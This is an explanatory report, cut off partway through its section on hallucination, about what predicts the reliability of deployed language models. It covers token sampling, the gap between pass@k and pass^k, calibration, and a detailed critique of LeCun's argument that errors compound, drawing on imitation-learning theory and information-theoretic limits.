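# What predicts the reliability of deployed language models

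## How language models produce text, and what it means for one to be reliable

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and produces a continuation of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do many coding assistants, research tools and customer-service systems. Reliability means how dependably such a system does its task in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by over 100 independent experts, states that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. It calls this the "evaluation gap".

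According to a well-known argument, language models cannot be reliable over long answers because they write one small piece of text at a time and small errors multiply. Judging that argument, or any test result offered as a forecast, requires knowing how a model writes and what it means for a model to be reliable.

### One token at a time

Language models read and write in tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula, the softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A token with score z_i gets the probability

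p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator usually chooses. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case. A customer-service system has read the words "refund order please", and its vocabulary holds only four possible next tokens, each of which stands for an action.

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
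|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The software usually picks the next token by sampling, which means drawing it at random according to these probabilities. At a temperature of 1, this system would look up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and deny the request in about two. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the most likely token, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. The formula would divide by zero at a temperature of zero, so "temperature zero" is shorthand for always taking the top-scoring token.

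The model then adds the chosen token to the text and scores its whole vocabulary again with the longer text as input. It repeats this loop, called autoregressive generation, until the answer ends. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so one different draw can change the rest of the answer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different sequences of twenty tokens. Often a different draw changes only the wording, but when software acts on the text, one customer can get a refund while another with the same complaint does not.

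Output often varies even at temperature zero, which in theory should remove the variation. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

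The cause was the serving software. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives very slightly different scores, which can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. When the researchers switched to routines that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, the job took 42 seconds with them and 26 seconds with the standard software.

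Neither version of Feynman's birthplace is wrong, however, and eighty texts may all work equally well. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore advises operators to decide first whether they need identical text or stable task performance. Most need stable task performance, so they should compare task outcomes and ignore the wording.

### From model to product

Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate working before they give a final answer, which helps most in mathematics, coding and science. The model generates this working in the same token-by-token loop as the answer, so it samples many more tokens before it answers than a model that replies at once.

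An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. It needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold interprets the model's text as an action, such as a database query, carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This second loop runs around the token loop and makes the agent's behavior depend on outside conditions. A web page may have changed since the last run, or a database may not respond in time, and the temperature setting controls neither. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, testing an agent means testing the model and the scaffold together.

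A customer uses a model together with standing instructions, tools and serving software, and each of these can make the product better or worse while the model stays the same. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. Once a session had sat idle for over an hour, a bug made the software discard the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn. A new instruction also capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and most final replies at 100, which lowered results on one evaluation by 3%. The interface through which programmers call the same models directly was unaffected, so a forecast based only on the model would have missed the deterioration.

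### Two systems with the same accuracy

Accuracy is the average share of tasks that a system does correctly, and many published test results consist of that number alone. It doesn't show whether a system fails consistently on certain tasks or occasionally on all of them. For example, two hypothetical systems could both have an accuracy of 90%. System A always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while System B has a 90% chance of succeeding on any task, independently on each attempt. If each system took a large test once, their scores would be about the same.

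Researchers summarise a model's repeated attempts at a task in two ways. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can run the candidate solutions and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a simulated customer-service test, added the second, pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts succeed, because a shop or an airline cannot pick the best of five conversations afterwards.

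| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@5 | 0.90 | 1 − 0.1^5 = 0.99999 |
| pass^5 | 0.90 | 0.9^5 = 0.59 |

To estimate these figures, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. For one task, pass^k is C(c,k) / C(n,k), the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes, and pass@k is 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k). The tester averages both over the tasks. These estimates require more than one run per task, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that published work on agents too often rests on a single run. The raw counts also show which tasks an agent solves in every run and which it solves in only some, a distinction used in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026). After five runs of 100 tasks, System A would have 90 in the first group and none in the second, and System B about 59 and 41.

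A and B are the two ends of a range. Let p be a system's success rate on one task, and suppose that attempts at the same task are independent. Then pass^k is the average of p^k over the tasks. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives its lower limit, which is the average of p, raised to the power k. The upper limit is the average of p itself, because p^k is never larger than p. So any system with 90% accuracy has a pass^5 between 0.59 and 0.90, and a figure near 0.90 means that the system tends to fail on the same tasks each time.

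Real systems fall between having the same chance of success on every task and always failing on the same tasks. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model when Yao and colleagues tested it in 2024, completed about 61% of their retail tasks on a single try, and its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight tries at a task, was about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 2% if every task had the same 61% chance of success, and 61% if it had always failed on the same tasks. Anthropic multiplies accuracy by itself to turn 75% per try into 42% over three tries. This shortcut is correct for a single task or for a system with the same success rate on every task. If a system always completes half of its tasks and has a 50% chance on each of the others, its accuracy is also 75%, but its pass^3 is 56%.

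System A is more useful to an operator who can learn which requests it fails on. Suppose that 1,000 requests come in and the staff can handle 100 of them by hand. If the operator knows that System A fails on, for instance, returns paid for with a gift card, the staff can take those 100 requests and System A will get the other 900 right. System B's failures can't be predicted, so whichever 100 requests the staff take, they will catch on average 10 of the 100 failures, and one in ten of the remaining answers will still be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about real agents, arguing that a fixed, identifiable set of failures allows targeted debugging and safeguards that aren't possible when the failures change from run to run.

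A has the advantage only if someone can identify which requests it will get wrong. Otherwise, A fails as often as B and is worse for a customer whose request it gets wrong, because retrying never helps. B also does better wherever wrong answers are easy to recognise. The usual example is software checked by a trustworthy set of tests, where five attempts raise B's success rate to 99.999% while A's stays at 90%.

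### What a dependable system does

*New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's plain-language account of their research, compares a reliable machine to a reliable coworker. People expect a reliable coworker to do more than perform well on average. They also expect the same job to go the same way tomorrow, and some warning when the coworker is unsure. The technical version, by Rabanser and colleagues, splits reliability into twelve metrics, but five concepts cover most of it. The imagined cases below are the researchers' own.

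A system is consistent if it produces the same outcome each time it runs the same task. An airline's agent that approves a refund in three runs and refuses the identical request in two is inconsistent, regardless of the refund policy. Consistency alone is worth little, since a system that always fails is perfectly consistent. A system is robust if its performance holds up when details that should not matter change. A booking agent that correctly interprets "Friday morning" but searches for the wrong date when given "Friday AM" is not robust.

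Calibration and discrimination both describe a system's stated confidence and are easily confused. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If a code reviewer gives its warnings 90% confidence but only 55% of them are correct, it is badly calibrated, and a team that lets it block changes automatically will block a lot of good code. Discrimination is whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. If the reviewer gives every warning 70% confidence and 70% of them are correct, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell which warnings to believe. The usual measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

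Severity is how much harm a failure does. Two file-managing agents may each complete 80% of their tasks, but one that sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder does less harm than one that has permanently deleted files from a shared drive. How much any of these properties matters depends on whether a person checks the system's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone.

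### What counts as predicting it

Predicting reliability means stating a forecast before the outcome is known and then comparing it with what happened, so explaining a failure afterward doesn't count. The forecast also has to beat a simple baseline. If a system is 90% accurate, someone who predicts that every answer will be correct will be right 90% of the time without identifying any of the wrong answers.

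The Brier score is a common measure of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who knows only that System A or B is right 90% of the time, and so always predicts 0.9, scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. A more sophisticated method has to score below that to be useful. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses a more demanding baseline, comparing the Brier scores of a separate predictor with those of GPT-3 models' own estimates of their success.

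Forecasts of reliability can aim at three things, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. The most modest target is the average failure rate, but even that depends on the mix of requests. If the kind of request that System A fails on grows from 10% of the traffic to 20%, A's failure rate doubles, while B's stays the same. Classical engineering handles this by defining reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues note that for agents, the field has not yet settled what counts as a failure, what requests to expect or what the conditions are.

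A more ambitious goal is to predict which inputs will fail. System A's failures are fully predictable in principle, so a perfect forecaster would score 0 on it. On System B, no forecast made before the attempt can do better than 0.09, however much the forecaster knows about the task. *PredictaBoard* (2025) tests this kind of forecast on real models. It pairs each model with an "assessor", a separate predictor that estimates from the question whether the model will answer correctly. It also provides results for individual questions so that researchers can test their assessors on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of material.

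The last target is whether a particular answer is wrong. It is the only one of the three that helps to separate B's good answers from its bad ones. The answer itself can be used as evidence, so one can run the code, check the quotation or look at the probabilities the model assigned to its words. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) distinguishes such checks from a model's estimates of its chances on a question, made without reference to any specific answer. It also cites a finding that people could not reliably tell whether a statement was correct from explanations that language models wrote in support of it, even when the models' token probabilities were well calibrated.

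## The argument that errors multiply with every token

The best-known case against token-by-token writing comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and New York University professor who was chief AI scientist at Meta when he made it. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, draws a tree of all possible token sequences with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. Each token that the model writes has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

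P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

which shrinks toward zero as n grows. LeCun concludes that autoregressive language models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The formula rests on four premises:

- Every token has the same chance e of being wrong.
- Errors are independent, so what happened at earlier tokens doesn't change the chance of an error at the next one.
- Errors are permanent. Once an answer has left the tree of correct answers, nothing written later can bring it back.
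- There is a definite set of correct continuations, and a token is wrong if it leaves that set.

LeCun acknowledges that the argument assumes errors are independent. He called this "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The trade publication PPC Land reported that his slides for a September 2025 seminar include the words "assuming independence of errors".

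If all four premises hold, small differences in e matter enormously:

| Chance of error per token | 100 tokens correct | 1,000 tokens correct | 10,000 tokens correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically never |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) expresses the same decay as a half-life. The chance of success halves about every 70 tokens when e is 1%, and about every 700 when it is 0.1%. Cutting e to a tenth therefore allows answers to be ten times as long with the same chance of success. A reasoning model that writes 50,000 tokens would need an e of about two in a million to be right 90% of the time.

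### What the chain rule allows

LeCun blames the autoregressive form itself. But by the chain rule of probability, any distribution over texts is a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x_1, …, x_n) = p(x_1) × p(x_2 | x_1) × … × p(x_n | x_1, …, x_{n−1})

A model that writes one token at a time can reproduce the distribution of texts by an author who never makes a mistake. Suppose that such an author, asked for the capital of Australia, writes "It is Canberra" 70% of the time and just "Canberra" 30% of the time. A model that starts with "It" with probability 0.7 and "Canberra" with probability 0.3, and always follows "It" with "is Canberra", will give each answer as often as the author does. It draws its tokens at random, but its per-token error rate, e, is zero. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) accordingly treats token-by-token writing and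 whole-document writing as statistically equivalent.

The equivalence doesn't account for how hard those probabilities are to compute. Cao and Vempala give the example of a sentence that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program that can compose the sentence in any order picks two primes, multiplies them and fills in the product. A model that writes from left to right has the product first and must then factor it. Nobody knows a fast way to factor the product of two large random primes.

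*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some distributions, whole texts are easy to score but next-token probabilities are NP-hard even to approximate. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also solve a huge family of problems for which nobody has found one. For example, suppose each text consists of a logical formula followed by a list of true and false values that satisfy it. Anyone can check such a text quickly by putting the values into the formula. But to give the right probabilities for the token after the formula, a model must work out whether any satisfying values exist and how they begin, which is NP-hard. More training data doesn't help. To get these probabilities right, the model would need a number of parameters that grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text.

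The proof assumes that the model does a limited (polynomial) amount of computation per token and, as most theorists believe, that NP-hard problems have no compact shortcuts. It is about texts that grow without limit, so it doesn't rule out good answers at any particular length.

A newer theorem comes closer to LeCun's conclusion. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them. Under this assumption, there are texts that a program can easily generate and compress perfectly, but that no efficient autoregressive model can predict well. The model's excess loss, which is how much worse its predictions are than the best possible ones, grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. The theorem guarantees only that some such texts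 exist, and it gives no reason to expect the same of ordinary prose or code.

Hard next-token problems also produce a different pattern of failure from the one in LeCun's formula, where every token carries a small risk of error. In the factoring example, the model writes "The prime factors of" without difficulty and then almost certainly fails at the first factor.

Writing out intermediate steps makes some of these problems easier. LeCun objects that a language model does the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question, so total computation is proportional to the length of the answer. A reasoning model can therefore do more computation by writing more. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites earlier proofs that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can solve more problems if they write enough intermediate steps. In the setup of *Autoregressive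 Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), the growing text serves as memory. The model reads through a window that moves along the text, and adds symbols at the end to read later. Such a system can in principle carry out any computation, although a hard enough problem may take too many steps to be practical.

Reasoning models are more likely to get the final answer right when they write out their working. If (1 − e)^n described these models, the extra tokens would make a right answer less likely, so at least one premise of the compounding-error argument must be wrong for them.

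### When the chance of error varies

There is an exact version of the formula that needs neither independence nor a constant error rate. Let h_t be the hazard rate at token t, which is the chance that this token leaves the set of correct answers, given that all the earlier ones stayed inside it. Then

P(correct) = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_n)

LeCun's formula is the special case in which every hazard rate equals e. If the hazard rates fall quickly enough, the product doesn't go to zero. With rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of a correct answer stays above one half however long the answer gets.

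Errors may also be concentrated in certain questions. Suppose that a model never errs on half of the questions it receives and has a 2% chance of error per token on the other half. Its average chance of error at the start of an answer is 1%. At 100 tokens it gets 57% of the answers right, compared with 37% under LeCun's formula, and at 1,000 tokens it gets 50% right, compared with 0.004%. The same calculation gave System A a higher pass^5 than System B at equal accuracy. A long answer to one of the error-prone questions will still almost certainly be wrong.

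Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose that the risk lies in a small number of "key" tokens, such as factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic. Local grammar and the surrounding text largely determine the others. Their formula has two error rates:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where k is the number of key tokens and e_non approaches zero as context builds up. They cite a measurement by other researchers that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If those are the key tokens, each has a 1% chance of being wrong and the rest are safe, an answer of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens and is correct 40% of the time.

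At 10,000 tokens, however, 9% means 900 key tokens, and the chance of a correct answer falls to about 0.01%. If the share of key tokens is fixed, the chance of success still decays exponentially, but more slowly. To avoid exponential decay, the number of key tokens, k, must grow more slowly than the total number of tokens, n. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that k might grow with the logarithm or the square root of n, or stop growing once the model has settled the main facts. If k stopped at 90, the chance of success would stay at 40% for any longer answer.

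They argued for this but did not measure it. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that they have not fitted their decay curves to data. The 9% figure only weakly supports slow growth, because it is a share of tokens and measures dependence on distant context rather than mistakes. The proposal is a reasonable hypothesis about where errors happen, but it doesn't yet predict how often a given model will fail.

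### Recovery

The premise that errors are permanent matters most for models that write out their working, because such a model can make an error in the third line of a calculation, correct it in the eighth and still reach the right answer.

A simple model with two states shows how much difference this makes. At each step the output is either on track or off track. Suppose that an on-track output has a 1% chance of going wrong at the next step, and an off-track output has a 20% chance of recovering. If x is the chance of being on track now, the chance after one more step is

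0.99x + 0.20(1 − x)

The chance that an output is on track settles at x = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, where losses and recoveries balance. If the output starts on track, the chance falls close to that level within about 20 steps and then stays there.

| Steps | On track at the end, with recovery | No error at any step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.7% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 95.2% | 36.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.2% | 0.004% |

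The share of time the output is on track in the long run depends on how the recovery chance compares with the error chance. If both were 1% at each step, the output would be on track half the time. If the recovery chance were 0.1% instead, it would be on track 9% of the time.

Which column applies depends on how people use the text. The middle column applies to a mathematics problem in which only the final answer counts. The right-hand column applies when every token has to be right, as in a data file that another program will read. One wrong digit in such a file spoils a record, and a later correction doesn't remove it. The right-hand column also applies to an agent's irreversible actions. If a customer-service agent refunds the wrong order, it can correct itself in later text, but that doesn't return the money.

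Recovery also makes it less clear what counts as a correct continuation. Suppose a model writes "7 × 8 = 54, no, 56" and goes on to the right answer. If the whole text counts as correct, "54" never left LeCun's tree, and e covers only mistakes that the model never repairs. The premise that errors are permanent is then true by definition, but e is much smaller than the rate of visible mistakes, and nobody can measure it by checking tokens one at a time. If "54" does count as leaving the tree, e is easy to measure, but the premise is false because the model recovered.

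In a May 2026 post, Miranda proposes comparing a recovery model of this kind with LeCun's formula on systems that include a verifier, a program that checks each piece of output. Miranda's example is Lean, which checks formal proofs. The post includes no measurements.

A checker could greatly reduce the number of tokens needed to produce a correct text. With an error chance of 1% per token and no recovery, a model would need about 23,000 attempts on average to write a flawless text of 1,000 tokens, or some 23 million tokens in total. If the same model, with the same error rate, wrote the text in ten pieces of 100 tokens and redid each piece until it passed a perfect checker, it would need under three attempts per piece on average, or about 2,700 tokens. The saving depends on having a checker for partial work. Lean can check a proof step by step, but nothing comparable exists for most essays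 or business decisions.

### What the theory of imitation proves

Researchers studied compounding errors in imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task by copying an expert's demonstrations, more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. A language model's basic training is a form of imitation learning in which human authors are the expert and the next token is the action to copy. The model trains only on situations the expert encountered, so once it makes a mistake, it may face a situation that does not appear in its training data.

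Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, prove a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has H steps worth one point each, and the learner errs on a fraction ε of steps when it is in the expert's situations. It makes at most about εH mistakes before it leaves those situations, and each can lose it up to H points, so the loss is at most about εH². With ε at 0.1%, the bound is 10 of 100 points on a 100-step task and 40 of 200 on a 200-step task, so doubling the length doubles the share of points that can be lost.

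This is a worst case, in which one mistake ruins everything after it. If the whole task is worth one point, as when someone marks an answer right or wrong, the bound becomes εH, which is close to the failure rate in LeCun's formula when εH is small. To remedy this, Ross and Bagnell trained the learner over several rounds in which it acted for itself, and they tested the method on a racing game and on Mario Bros. Later work on such interactive training found that the loss grows only in proportion to H if an expert could take over after any single mistake and lose no more than a fixed number of points.

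Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that errors need not grow with length even without interaction. They analyse training with log-loss, the standard objective for language models, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the action that the expert took. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the loss is of order

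R × log|Π| / N

where R is the range of possible total payoffs, |Π| is the number of candidate models and N is the number of demonstrations. The length H does not appear. This works because log-loss training controls the difference between the learner's whole sequences and the expert's. If that total difference stays fixed while the sequences get longer, the average error per step has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/H. Under the theorem's assumptions, then, LeCun's e is not a constant that carries over from short texts to long ones, because each longer demonstration also contains more steps to learn from.

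The assumptions are demanding. One of the candidate models must match the expert exactly, and training must find the candidate with the lowest loss. The model must share parameters across steps, as language models do, because using separate parameters for each step brings back a factor of H. The total payoff must stay within a fixed range. If the model can earn a point at each step, the loss grows in proportion to H, and for experts who choose randomly among actions, as writers in effect do, it can grow with H². In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner did no worse on longer tasks. Small tests of text generation gave broadly similar results, although Foster and colleagues call them "more nuanced".

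Cao and Vempala prove that if a language model is trained by minimising next-token loss over recurrent neural networks of a suitable size, no small test that looks at k tokens in a row can distinguish its continuations from real text by more than a chosen margin. The required size depends on k but not on the length of the document. They present this as an answer to the problem of accumulating error. But each of their tests starts from a real passage of the document and covers only the model's next k tokens, so the result is little evidence of how the model continues after thousands of tokens of its own. The bound on running time also grows exponentially with k.

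Real models don't meet the condition that one candidate matches the expert exactly, since no network of practical size reproduces the distribution of all text on the internet. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this "misspecified" case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They measure the gap between a model's distribution over whole texts and the true one with the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when the two are identical. They show that in some cases the best available model has a small gap at every length, but next-token training with log-loss picks a model whose gap grows in proportion to length. For example, if the best model's gap is 0.0001, the trained model's could be around 0.01 at 100 tokens and around 1 at 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

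The data contain enough information for better training to avoid this growth. A known statistical method finds a model whose gap is within a constant factor of the best model's at any length, but it requires an optimisation that is impractical to compute. Any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token, as next-token training does, has bad cases in which the factor grows at least in proportion to length.

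Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that, for a simplified class of models and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can make the factor grow more slowly than polynomially. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, extra computation can divide the factor by any chosen constant.

This is the best theoretical support for LeCun's argument, but it concerns training rather than writing one token at a time. Its value as a forecast is also limited, because the proofs construct bad cases and nobody knows how closely human language resembles them. The Hellinger distance measures how much a model's texts differ from its sources, not how often they are wrong, and a model that was more accurate than the average web page would also differ from it. Developers also no longer rely on imitation alone. They use reinforcement learning on answers that the models wrote themselves, so training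 covers situations that the models' own mistakes create.

### LeCun's alternative

LeCun wants a system to settle on its whole answer before it writes any of it. In the design he described on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a network takes a question and a candidate answer and produces a single number, the energy, which is low when the two fit well. The system searches for a low-energy answer among abstract representations, which he compares to thoughts, rather than among strings of words. A simple autoregressive decoder then turns the chosen representation into text, one token at a time.

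LeCun adds a world model for action in the physical world, which predicts the result of each possible action. His example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The system would first plan at a high level (get to the airport, catch a plane) and then fill in smaller steps, such as going down to the street and hailing a taxi. It would learn its world model with a method he calls JEPA, which predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel or word. LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and The Decoder reported that he planned to continue this research at a new company.

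Judging whole answers addresses a weakness of choosing one token at a time. Suppose a model gives the opening token A a probability of 60% and B a probability of 40%, and that A has three equally likely continuations while B has only one. Choosing the most probable token at each step produces an answer with a probability of 20%, although the answer that begins with B has a probability of 40%. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that finding the most probable whole answer can be hard even when every next-token probability is easy to compute.

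The alternative, an energy-based model, can require far more computation. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares how each kind of model turns its scores into probabilities. An autoregressive model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens adds up 50,000 terms at each step, or a million for a text of 20 tokens. An energy-based model that scores whole texts would have to add up one term for every possible text of that length, or about 10^94. A system that only compares candidate answers can skip that sum, but it still has to find good candidates. Lin and colleagues also note that energy-based models can represent some distributions that autoregressive models cannot, but give up efficient sampling.

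Scoring a whole answer also doesn't guarantee that the score is right. If the energy function makes mistakes, a thorough search may find the wrong answers that it rates highly. Where a trustworthy checker exists, an autoregressive model can use it too, by writing several candidates and keeping one that passes. Miranda describes Lean's proof checker as a hand-built energy function that assigns zero energy to a valid proof and infinite energy to an invalid one.

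### The best case for the argument

LeCun's conclusion of exponential decay can hold even if errors are dependent and the error rate varies. It holds if every token, whatever came before it, has at least a small chance f of introducing a mistake that is never repaired. Every hazard rate in the exact formula is then at least f, so the chance of success is at most (1 − f)^n.

Fatal errors still accumulate even if the model can recover from ordinary ones. In the two-state example, adding a 0.001% chance of a fatal error at each step would leave the output on track 94% of the time after 1,000 steps but only 35% of the time after 100,000.

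Such errors have plausible sources. LeCun stresses that the prompts used in training are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. He says developers can cover perhaps 80% of what people ask, but no amount of fine-tuning will cover the long tail that remains. For example, he describes models that answer an English question well but produce nonsense when someone translates a few of its words into another language. A model that has drifted into generating strange text may likewise have few training examples of how to recover. An agent may be unable to undo a folder deletion or a completed payment, even if it detects the mistake at once.

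In this form, though, the argument no longer applies only to autoregressive models. A human writer with some minimum chance of a fatal mistake on every page will also fail eventually, and so will a planner of LeCun's kind with some minimum chance of a fatal mistake in every action. Systems differ in the size of f and the number of steps in the job.

Miranda hypothesizes that the leading labs have used more and better data, more computation and heavy post-training to reduce the error rate until the usable length exceeds what most users need. If f, the chance of a fatal error at each step, were one in a million, a job of 10,000 steps would fail about 1% of the time. The evidence offered for the hypothesis is circumstantial. In 2022 a person had to supervise nearly every step a model took, and by 2026 models routinely took long sequences of steps unsupervised, although they still used the same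 kind of architecture.

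## Limits that hold whatever the architecture

A system that composed its whole answer before writing any of it, as LeCun proposes, would still get some requests wrong. Suppose a shop charges members less for a kettle, and a customer asks the price. If the request doesn't show whether the customer is a member, no system can reliably give the right price. Other limits come from the training data and from how developers score answers.

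### Missing information

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, turns the problem of missing facts into a general bound. The bound uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely answers make one bit of uncertainty, and four make two bits. Let X be the request and Y the right answer. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right answer before anyone sees the request, and I(X;Y) is the part of it that the request removes. The reliability ceiling is the share removed:

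R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

Suppose the shop sells only kettles and toasters, and customers ask about them equally often. Each product has a member price and a standard price, all four prices are different, and half the customers are members. Before the request arrives, the four prices are equally likely, so H(Y) is 2 bits. The request names the product, which leaves two possible prices, so it removes 1 bit and R* is 0.5.

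No generator can exceed the ceiling, because its answer depends only on the request and, if it samples, on random draws that are independent of the right price. By the data-processing inequality, processing a request can lose information about the right price but can't add any. This holds for any architecture and any amount of training, and it would hold for a human clerk who saw only the request.

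Majumdar splits the shortfall into two parts:

1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

The resolvable gap, δ_r, comes from missing facts that someone could supply. In the shop, the customer's membership record would close the whole gap and raise R* to 1. Document searches, tools and clarifying questions can all supply such facts, but Majumdar proves that they can't raise the ceiling by more than δ_r. The subjective gap, δ_u, comes from judgments with no fixed right answer, such as whether a poem is moving. The border between the two is debatable. Majumdar counts a user's style preferences as resolvable but aesthetic judgments as subjective, and one person's taste in poems could be either.

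Despite its name, the reliability ceiling is not a success rate. The shop's best strategy is to quote whichever price is more common for the product, and its accuracy can be far from R*:

| Products | Customers who are members | R* | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.68 | 90% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 0.91 | 50% |

With 1,024 products, the request supplies ten bits by identifying one of them. The missing bit is a small share of the total, but whether the price is right still depends on it.

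Majumdar also derives a lower bound on the chance of failure:

P(failure) ≥ (H(Y) − log(2N)) / (L log|V|) − R*

Here N is the largest number of right answers that one output could match, L is the length of the output in tokens and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For the shop in the first row, with N = 1, a five-token answer and a vocabulary of 50,000, the right-hand side is 1/78 − 0.5. This is negative, so the bound is uninformative, even though the best possible system fails half the time. Majumdar acknowledges that the bound is trivial when the right answer is nearly determined, and that R* can't be observed directly. Another result, that success declines exponentially with output length, relies on the same assumption as LeCun's argument, that later tokens never undo an error.

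As indirect evidence, Majumdar compares the best published scores on different kinds of benchmark. The top scores are nearly perfect on mathematics benchmarks where the leading models have converged, but on most writing benchmarks these models have converged well below the maximum. Different ceilings would produce this pattern, but so would inconsistent grading of writing or weaknesses that the leading models share.

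A system that cannot always give the right answer can still avoid giving a wrong one. The shop's system could ask whether the customer is a member, or quote both prices. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable, but that a model can abstain rather than give a false answer.

### Facts too rare to learn

Models often invent a plausible but false answer, called a hallucination, instead of abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to both main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. In post-training, developers turn the resulting base model into an assistant, usually with example answers and rewards.

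Their result on pretraining connects writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can take this test if it labels a statement valid whenever it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, prove that

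error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false, and |V| is now the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares how often the model's texts and real texts fall above the threshold. It measures calibration, but of the probabilities that the model gives to texts, not of any confidence it states. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If it were large, the model could predict its training text better just by scaling all its above-threshold probabilities up or down together.

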